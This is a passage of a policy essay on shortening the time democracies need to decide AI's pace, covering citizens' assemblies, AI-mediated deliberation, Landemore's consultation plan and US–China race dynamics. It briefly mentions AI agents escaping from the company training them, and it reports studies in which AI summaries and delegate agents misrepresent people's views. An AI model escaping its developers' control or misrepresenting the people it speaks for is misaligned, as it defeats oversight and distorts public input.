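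A late decision is harder to enforce once people can run the AI on their own computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models. If that still holds, a law that takes 26 months will arrive when people can already run the capability at home, and officials will have to police those users in addition to a few companies.

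A downloadable Chinese model took about five months to catch up with Mythos Preview at building exploits, which gives a more specific deadline. A standing body could have decided what to do about such models two months before that deadline, although an American one would have had no power over the Chinese developer. The new assembly's law would have taken effect 21 months after the deadline.

But society changes more slowly than AI test scores. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a November report tested six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Because organisations adopt new tools slowly, a delay of 26 months may be acceptable for deciding how schools should use AI tutors, but is far too long for deciding whether a developer may publish a model's weights.

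### Preparing the decision in advance

Governments could shorten the 26 months in several ways. The next table shows each change separately, with the rest of the process unchanged.

| Change to the 26-month process | Months saved | New latency |
|---|---|---|
| A standing assembly considers the question | 3 | 23 |
| AI makes convening and deliberating instant | 7 | 19 |
| Parliament grants emergency powers in advance | 12 | 14 |
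| A trigger detects the problem, and existing law authorises the response | 13 | 13 |

**Standing assemblies** save the time it takes to create a new body. In 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community, which has about 80,000 people, set up a permanent citizens' council. Its 24 members, drawn by lot, serve for 18 months. They choose subjects and call separate assemblies to study them. The parliament has to debate the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any.

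That arrangement removes the need to persuade a government to hold an assembly, the step that has delayed Ireland's. The organisers still have to recruit members for each subject. A country could save more time by keeping one trained assembly ready for questions about AI, but lobbyists would then know whom to approach, and long-serving members might start to think like the experts they meet. Replacing a third of the members every six months, for example, would limit both problems. A standing assembly without legal powers would still have to wait for parliament, as the 23 months in the table show.

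**Emergency powers agreed beforehand** save more time. Amodei wants AI regulated much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates air safety in the United States. In March 2019, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after one crashed in Ethiopia. Congress did not need to pass anything because the FAA already had the power to do so.

The power did not guarantee a prompt decision, though. Another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia more than four months earlier, and the FAA had let the model keep flying. Many other countries grounded it before the United States did. Granting powers in advance removes the wait for a law, but the regulator still has to recognise the danger and be willing to act on it.

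An assembly can take its time setting limits on these powers before a danger appears, because latency is measured only from the first sign of one. But it may prepare for the wrong danger. An assembly in 2023 might have written careful limits for models that help people make weapons and never considered agents that escape from the company training them. The limits should therefore leave the regulator a short, general power to act on unlisted dangers.

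**Triggers** can take effect without anyone deciding at the time. For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%. This happened four times in March 2020. The rule works because everyone agrees on share prices from second to second, but AI has no measure that clear.

A law that required a review once a model reached a certain benchmark score would have to specify the test conditions, or a developer could choose the ones that suited it. Suppose the threshold were 80% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, GPT-6 Astra would have triggered the review on the adapted setup but not on the standard one, where its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers selected. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model.

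### Can AI make deliberation faster?

The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which a Google DeepMind team described in 2024 and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The team's study involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026).

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI mediation works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements of what the group might agree on, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings as if they were ballots and shows the group the leading statements. The members rank them, criticise the winner and vote again on revised versions.

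*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that an AI mediator wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. Each question took about 15 minutes in total. More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, and the groups ended up less divided than they began.

Whether the machine treats minorities fairly depends on what one measures. Tessler and colleagues report that its first statements gave minority opinions roughly proportional weight and its revised ones gave them extra weight. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* points out that the participants' own opinions tended to move towards the majority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) criticises the method of counting the rankings because it can let a slight majority override a minority. For example, suppose three people in a group of five slightly prefer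 statement X to statement Y, while the other two find X unacceptable but could accept Y. X wins by 3 to 2, though Y would be the better statement of common ground.

AI can also help people prepare for a discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three activities before they discussed a policy in groups of three. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons and how an opponent might think. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups had better discussions than the video groups, by a modest 0.31 standard deviations, and most of the gain came in groups whose members disagreed.

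The same language model ran the chatbot and scored those discussions, so the scores may have been biased towards a style of argument that the chatbot's questions had encouraged. The researchers checked a sample of 108 messages by hand and compared the scores with another model's, which reduces this concern but doesn't rule out bias. The chatbot also added seven minutes to the process, so the experiment is evidence that AI can improve deliberation, but not that it can shorten it.

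Online platforms make deliberation quicker to organise. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford system that manages the speaking queue and agenda for groups of 8 to 15 people and prompts quiet members to speak. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. In a Finnish trial the paper cites, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. An organiser could therefore run hundreds of groups at once without booking venues or training moderators, but would still have to recruit participants.

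Some deliberation cannot go faster without losing its purpose. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that AI should make information easier to reach but should not shorten the work of understanding other people and changing one's mind. If they are right, a good process would save less than the seven months in the table. Saving all seven would still leave 19 months, because AI mediators do not persuade a legislature to vote.

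### Agents that stand in for the public

A more radical way to save people's time is to let software deliberate for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user, remembers the answers and joins debates while the user is away. The agents write opinions and proposals, then rank them to find a winner. Users can correct what their agent wrote, and a weekly email points them to the contribution most likely to misrepresent them.

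The site had 159 agents and 140 debates when Low and colleagues analysed it. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike (average similarity score 0.745) than those based on an interview about the subject (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, but it suggests that the agents' opinions partly reflected what the language model usually produces on a subject rather than their users' views.

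In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the topic of AI safety. Each of 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities. People rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when their own agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI took their views and wrote the policy. The other speakers in the discussion were AI agents, so the 7.6 does not show how satisfied people would be talking with other humans. When the researchers asked separately, people were evenly split between preferring agents and preferring a discussion with other humans.

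In an earlier part of the work, which used simulated people in 5,947 debates, agents moved the final budget closer to their users' wishes if they wrote longer messages or cooperated less. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude also had more influence than agents running on other models. In a real process, citizens who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, might get more than an equal say.

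Another result casts doubt on quick agreement. Anthis and colleagues first had agents write general rules for governing swarms of AI agents, and in 1,000 debates the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity. They disagreed only when they had to divide a fixed budget among competing priorities. A consultation that asks people worldwide to endorse "safe and beneficial AI" would probably also get rapid agreement, and a government would learn very little from it about how much delay people would accept for more safety.

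### Would people accept the result?

A summary of thousands of comments can leave people out without their knowing. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions from Americans and found that the summaries systematically under-represented minority positions. Better instructions may help, but there is no agreed standard. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) treats choosing a representative set of ideas from a large online debate as an open mathematical problem.

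People can also distrust a process before it starts. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, described tasks in a public deliberation to 1,850 Germans and told them at random that either AI or people would perform each one. People were less willing to take part when AI did the work, and expected the discussion to be worse. Those who saw large risks in AI were especially reluctant, while enthusiasts hardly minded. This is a more serious flaw in a consultation about AI than in one about other topics, because the people who most want to slow AI down would be the most likely to stay away.

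The respondents were judging a description, and people who try such tools may like them better, as participants did with the Habermas Machine. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, found some evidence that AI can help people accept a decision they dislike. An AI interviewer recorded people talking about their lives and their views on subjects such as the minimum wage, and completed more than 90 interviews of about 45 minutes in two days. In an experiment with 181 people, those who explored these recordings considered the decisions more legitimate, even though every decision went against them. However, the decisions did not affect anybody's wages, so participants had little to lose.

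Public bodies would need to check these systems before relying on them. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) argues that most lack the technical staff, purchasing rules and auditing ability to do so, and therefore depend on private suppliers. He also warns that a government that uses AI to process 50,000 responses in 48 hours may get a tidy report without the careful review that helps people understand one another. Training auditors and writing standards takes time, but governments can do both before they need a quick decision.

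### Landemore's plan in three tiers

In August 2026, Landemore proposed using AI companies' reach to consult people around the world quickly. She would prefer to start with citizens' assemblies in as many countries as possible, but fears there may not be time. OpenAI reported in June that ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users, and no government can contact that many people at once.

| Tier | Who takes part | What it would produce | Speed |
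|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run consultation | Users of the main AI services | A draft statement of what AI should do and never do | Within months |
| Online deliberation | People around the world, talking to each other with AI facilitators | A fuller text that people have tested and corrected | Slower, but still fast |
| Assemblies, with referendums where possible | Members of local and national assemblies, voters, then a global assembly | A text that confirms, changes or replaces the earlier ones | Several years |

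This order gives the world at least a first draft if AI advances as fast as Landemore fears, and lets the slower tiers correct it if there is more time. She also wants the first tier to report regional differences instead of averaging them away.

Most participants in the first tier would be people who already use AI, and collecting a huge number of answers would not correct for that. Suppose half of a country's people use chatbots, and 30% of users but 70% of non-users want slower development. The country is evenly split, but a consultation of users will find 30% support for slowing down, whether a thousand or a hundred million people answer. Landemore admits that the participants might be unrepresentative, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. But that correction took generations, and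 her plan assumes that the world may have only a few years.

Pollsters could survey a smaller random sample alongside the mass consultation. They could reach a few thousand people per country within weeks, including those who avoid AI. If the two groups gave different answers, the organisers would know how far to trust the larger group's.

The companies would also own the system that asked the questions and summarised the answers. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but she concedes that a few laboratories would still control all the models. The companies' interests would conflict most with the public's over whether to delay the next model. Landemore's proposed questions include what AI should never be allowed to do and who should govern it, but not how fast it should advance. An independent body would need to write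 the questions and publish the raw answers, with personal details removed, so that others could check the summary.

The plan is weakest on the last two parts of latency, because nobody would have to authorise or enforce the draft. Producing it within months would complete only the convening and some of the deliberating. Landemore compares the eventual text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but has gained influence over decades. She hopes that governments and companies that ignored the text would lose their reputation and their access to joint research or computer chips. Other governments would first have to agree to impose those penalties, and reaching that agreement would also take time.

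National parliaments could make the first tier more useful by making commitments in advance. For example, a parliament might promise to vote within 60 days on any limit that both the mass consultation and a random sample of the country's citizens supported. Members could still reject the limit, but they would have to do so in public, while the models it concerned were still new.

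## Should the public decide the pace of AI, and which public?

Faster public decisions are worth having only if the public should set the pace of AI. Critics say that the questions are too technical for the public and that majorities have no right to settle them. They also say that slowing down would put China ahead and result in deaths that AI could have prevented.

### Are the questions too technical?

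Even specialists disagree about how to tell whether an AI model is safe, partly because test scores can be misleading. A citizen who has studied AI for four days cannot settle such disputes, and most voters would have much less time. A public that misread the evidence might ban harmless research or allow a dangerous model to be released.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* gives the usual reply, which is that specialists should assess the risk and an assembly should decide how much risk is acceptable. But a limit on risk is hard to apply when the experts disagree about how large the risk is. Suppose an assembly will accept a 1% chance of a serious accident, and three independent teams put the chance for a new model at 0.1%, 0.5% and 10%. The assembly cannot work out which team is right, so it cannot tell whether the model is within its limit.

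The public can, however, decide beforehand what should happen when experts disagree. Developers may release this model if the rule is that most teams must put the risk below 1%, but not if every team must do so. Choosing between those rules means deciding how cautious to be under uncertainty, which is not an engineering question. Few members of parliament are engineers, yet they pass laws on medicines and aircraft. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a review board of non-specialist residents recommended workable safeguards for DNA research.

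The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the public from writing the tests, but a poor one for keeping it from setting the limits. A real difficulty is that whoever picks the experts can still influence the answer.

### Do majorities have the right?

Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land and build a mosque. If the town votes on everything built there, the mosque will probably lose, because most residents think it would teach a false religion. Masley calls this homogenising democracy, in which a majority makes everyone live by its idea of what is good. He prefers pluralist democracy, which gives people control over how their government treats them but stops them from imposing their way of life on others.

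He thinks some opponents of AI want the homogenising kind. If a quarter of a country likes a product, half hates it and the rest don't care, he doesn't think the dislike alone is a reason to take it away from those who want it. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots every day, so campaigners who claim that nobody is asking for data centres are ignoring many people.

In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless critics can show that serious harm will follow. Supporters of this approach say that nobody can list in advance all the good uses a ban would prevent. Voters can see the jobs a new product threatens, they argue, but not the companies and treatments that would have come from it.

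The best reply is that some AI systems might endanger the neighbours, while a mosque does not. People who dislike chatbots can ignore them, but they can't opt out of an epidemic that someone started with an AI system's help. Masley agrees, and thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours can get nuclear weapons and a right to demand that AI not make comparable weapons easy to obtain. He would also consider unusual measures against the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies.

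That leaves the effects in between, such as lost jobs and the pressure to adopt AI because everyone else has. The translators who all ended up poorer harmed each other only by competing, which free societies normally allow. A grocer, for example, cannot veto a new supermarket that may ruin him. But Masley himself shares the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that powerful people will come to need everyone else less. If that happened, ordinary competition would be weakening the protections a pluralist society relies on, and the public would have a strong claim to intervene.

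The liberty objection is convincing against votes on who may use a chatbot or what opinions it may express. It is also a fair way to judge local bans on data centres. A town that refuses one because of its electricity use or noise is protecting residents from harm, but a town that refuses one because most residents think AI is worthless is much closer to the town that refuses the mosque. Masley believes that data centres disturb their neighbours about as much as any other industry does. If he is right, a ban on data centres alone is hard to justify. The objection is weak against public limits on models that could cause a catastrophe.

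### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

In September, President Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Losing that race is a serious worry for anyone who cares about democracy. If Americans voted to slow down and China built transformative AI first, the Chinese government might gain so much military and economic power that American and European voters would lose control over many later decisions and could not vote to get it back.

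Whether this would happen depends on how long the delay is compared with the lead. If the United States is five months ahead and delays by two, it is still three months ahead. If it delays by a year while China carries on, it ends up seven months behind. A long halt by one country is therefore risky, much more so than a short one. The American government has not put protecting its lead above everything else. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China in return for a 25% fee (Babic and Wong, 2026, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*).

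Many public choices also have almost no effect on the AI race. A country can keep AI tutors out of its primary schools, or stop employers from using algorithms to reject job applicants, without slowing its AI laboratories.

Rivalry is also a reason to choose a fast pace, but voters can hear and accept that reason themselves, so it does not justify having someone else choose for them. However, much of the evidence about a rival is secret, and voters would have to rely on what officials told them. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States was in fact well ahead.

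### Would delay cost lives?

About 60 million people die each year. If AI-assisted medicine could eventually prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 20 million more preventable deaths, or about 55,000 a day. Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. People who call for caution seldom have to justify the delay to the patients who will die before a treatment arrives.

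The same arithmetic can support waiting. About 8.2 billion people are alive. If a year's delay reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point, it would save an average of 82 million lives, about four times the 20 million lost by waiting. The lives saved and lost would be equal if the delay reduced the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point (20 million ÷ 8.2 billion). Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, so people who agree on every known fact can still disagree about whether to wait.

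The figure of 20 million also depends on the assumption that a year's delay in AI means a year's delay in cures. If promising drugs are already waiting for clinical trials, a better model would mostly lengthen the queue, and delaying AI would do less harm.

People also have different things at stake. A seventy-year-old with heart disease may gain a lot from faster AI development, while a healthy child has more years to lose in a disaster. This is a strong reason to include patients in the decision and to avoid delays that achieve nothing, but not to leave the decision to companies that make money from going faster. Even Amodei, who makes the medical case passionately, thinks AI companies should slow down.

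### Who decides if the public does not?

If the public does not set the pace of AI, a few companies will continue to. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects to Altman's view that the world should accept some bad outcomes in exchange for AI's benefits, writing, "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice."

Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, with help from their governments. He trusts companies this far partly because he thinks they can push each other to behave better. He tells new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", but he leaves open who should have the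 final word on its pace.

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf replied in September that a company leader should not set the pace, however sincere. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. He especially doubts the plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn, they will soon apply for jobs there. If the company's own funders pay them well, they may end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

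Karpf is right that an inspector the company can send away is a weak check. He goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because the September essay called on governments to make other companies accept evaluators, and Amodei has since asked for legislation. Karpf and Amodei still disagree about how much the companies should shape those rules.

Government enforcement would not necessarily put the public in charge. In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, according to Hendrix, who notes that each poll worded the question differently. But their elected government has rejected a slowdown. A president wins office on dozens of issues at once, and most voters care more about prices than about AI.

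### Who counts as the public?

When a company in California releases a model, a call-centre worker in Manila may lose her job, and she cannot vote for anyone who regulates that company. If only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population, can decide how fast their companies develop AI, the other 96% have to accept the results of a decision they had no say in.

Many political theorists think that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This all-affected principle, which the American political scientist Robert Dahl discussed in 1970, seems obvious but is difficult to apply.

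Choosing which public should decide is difficult partly because nobody can know who is affected until the decision has been made. Suppose a country is deciding whether to restrict AI translation. Translators in Peru may keep their foreign clients if it does and lose them if it doesn't. Whether the vote affects them therefore depends on the result, which depends on who votes. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the only consistent answer is to give a vote to everyone whom any possible decision might affect. For most large questions, that would include nearly everyone on Earth.

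Equal votes also would not reflect how much each person stands to lose. A translator whose living is at risk would have the same say as a tourist who finds machine translation convenient. Votes could be weighted by what each person has at stake, but whoever measured the stakes would have much of the power. Children and people not yet born cannot vote, though they may live with AI the longest.

A rougher but more practical rule is to match the public to how far the decision's effects reach. Parents, pupils and teachers can decide whether their school uses an AI tutor. A town and the region that shares its electricity grid can decide on a data centre. Only decisions about models that could harm people everywhere need a worldwide public.

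Sharing power that widely means sharing it with people whose opinions others find offensive. Masley does not want to hear the Taliban's views on how a chatbot should behave, because he regards chatbots as private products, but he says their views would become relevant if AI came to determine almost everything that happens on Earth. He quotes an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, about the ethics board that Google announced in 2019. The board took two years to set up and had no legal power to block anything. One member, the president of a conservative think tank, had made hostile remarks about gay and transgender people. Protests followed, other members left, and the board collapsed within a week. A group that mirrored the world's population would include many people with views similar to that member's.

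### Two versions of the race

Landemore has long wanted a global assembly on AI. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for choosing ordinary people by lot. In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed that an assembly should help set the pace of frontier AI. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

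AI companies race each other within a larger race between the American and Chinese governments. American companies and officials argue against binding rules mainly by saying that China would win, so ending the race between countries would remove the best excuse for the race between companies.

Landemore and Tang think the race between countries, like the one between companies, is a stag hunt. Many people instead assume that both are prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table applies the invented payoffs from the companies' stag hunt to one country and compares them with those of a prisoner's dilemma, which differ in only one number.

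| What happens | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries slow down | 3 | 3 |
| This country races and the other slows down | 2 | 4 |
| Both countries race | 1 | 1 |
| This country slows down and the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, a country should slow down if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to slow down too. If trustworthy inspections raised American officials' estimate of that chance from 40% to 80%, that information alone would lead them to slow down.

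In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence that the other country will slow down does not make slowing down the better choice. If a country is 80% sure of it, racing is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4, against 2.4 for slowing down. Even with complete certainty, racing is worth 4 and slowing down 3. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would change this, but somebody has to be able to impose it. With a penalty of 2, a country that raced would get 2 instead of 4 if the other slowed down, and −1 instead of 1 if the other raced, so it would do better to slow down in both cases.

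Countries can sometimes punish each other for racing without an enforcer, if they expect to face the same choice between racing and slowing down again. Suppose each round has a 50% chance of leading to another, and a country that races once will face a race in every later round. Slowing down is worth 3 a round for an average of two rounds, or 6 in total. Racing is worth 4 now and 1 in each later round, and since there is one later round on average, the total is 5. The threat works only if there is a later round, and there may not be one if whoever wins the AI race wins for good.

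Trump's remark also suggests that he would like to race while China waits, so the prisoner's dilemma describes his position better. Cooperation in a stag hunt fails if even one government prefers to race, because the other then has no reason to wait. Babic and Wong argue that the contest between the two countries is a stag hunt, partly because one country's use of AI leaves no less of it for the other. For example, anybody can download and run the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. They are right about most commercial uses, where both countries can gain, but a military lead for one country is a disadvantage for the other.

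### Could an assembly provide the assurance?

Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires both verification and a witness all sides trust. Evaluators hired by American companies are unlikely to convince the Chinese government. An assembly of people from around the world, with no stake in any company, might be a better witness.

An assembly acting as a witness could not tell whether a data centre in China was training a forbidden model unless inspectors could get in, and only the Chinese government could admit them. The assembly's word would add little if the Chinese and American governments already trusted the inspectors, and it would have nothing reliable to report if they did not. Both governments would also have to trust the assembly itself. If its 1,000 members were allocated by population, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. American officials might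 dislike that split and doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely.

The assembly could still help decide what counts as slowing down. In the table this is a single clear choice, but each country could claim to be slowing down while exempting whatever it wanted to build next. A limit written by the assembly, rather than by either government, would give inspectors something definite to check and might be harder for either side to dismiss as the other's trick. The two governments have made a small start on sharing information. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though these reports would not reveal how fast either country was training new models.

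An assembly would help least in a prisoner's dilemma, because it could not impose the penalty for defecting. Landemore points out in DemocracyNext's *Politics Without Politicians* that groups of ordinary citizens can have binding power. In Michigan, a commission of 13 voters (four Republicans, four Democrats and five independents) draws the state's electoral maps. That commission gets its power from the state's constitution, and courts can enforce its decisions, but a global assembly would have no constitution or courts behind it.

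A global assembly would also leave out almost everybody. In a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang argues that a random sample of 1,000 people tends to reach the same conclusions as a much larger one, but concedes that most people would not be invited even if 10,000 took part, or about one person in 800,000 worldwide. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to binding assemblies of any size because everyone else is expected to defer to conclusions they had no part in reaching. Tang's answer is to hold many other meetings, open to anyone, that feed into the assembly. These would help people influence the result but would not give them a vote on it.

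### What exists so far

Landemore thinks the United Nations (UN) should convene the global assembly that would conclude her three-tier plan. The UN already has a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025. It is open to every member state and first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN describes it as an annual meeting where governments exchange good practice with companies, researchers and civil society, and look for common approaches. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates it only "partly open", because campaign groups face obstacles to meaningful participation. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, still see it as a rare opportunity while other routes to international co-operation are closing.

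The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring ordinary people into such meetings. About thirty organisations support it, and Connected by Data, a British non-profit, is running it for now. It builds on a similar track for climate policy that began at the COP30 summit in 2025, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026). The organisers have three formats in mind: short community conversations, longer and more structured community assemblies, and formal citizens' assemblies. They ran workshops in September to design a toolkit for the community assemblies.

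In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Tim Davies summarises the white paper he and three co-authors published in 2026. They want the leaders of international AI governance to create "docking points", places in the official process where governments have to hear and consider what assemblies around the world have concluded. They ask funders to pay for the assemblies and the institutions that would connect them. They also say that public participation cuts through political and corporate deadlock, but no assembly has yet done that for AI.

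A docking point would solve one problem the Swiss assembly had, which was that nobody was expecting its proposals. But it would offer only a hearing, and the Dialogue has no authority over any AI model. National governments have that authority, so an assembly's conclusions might achieve more if delegates took them home to their parliaments. The campaign's next chances to win a docking point are the 2027 Dialogue and the AI summit in Geneva that year.
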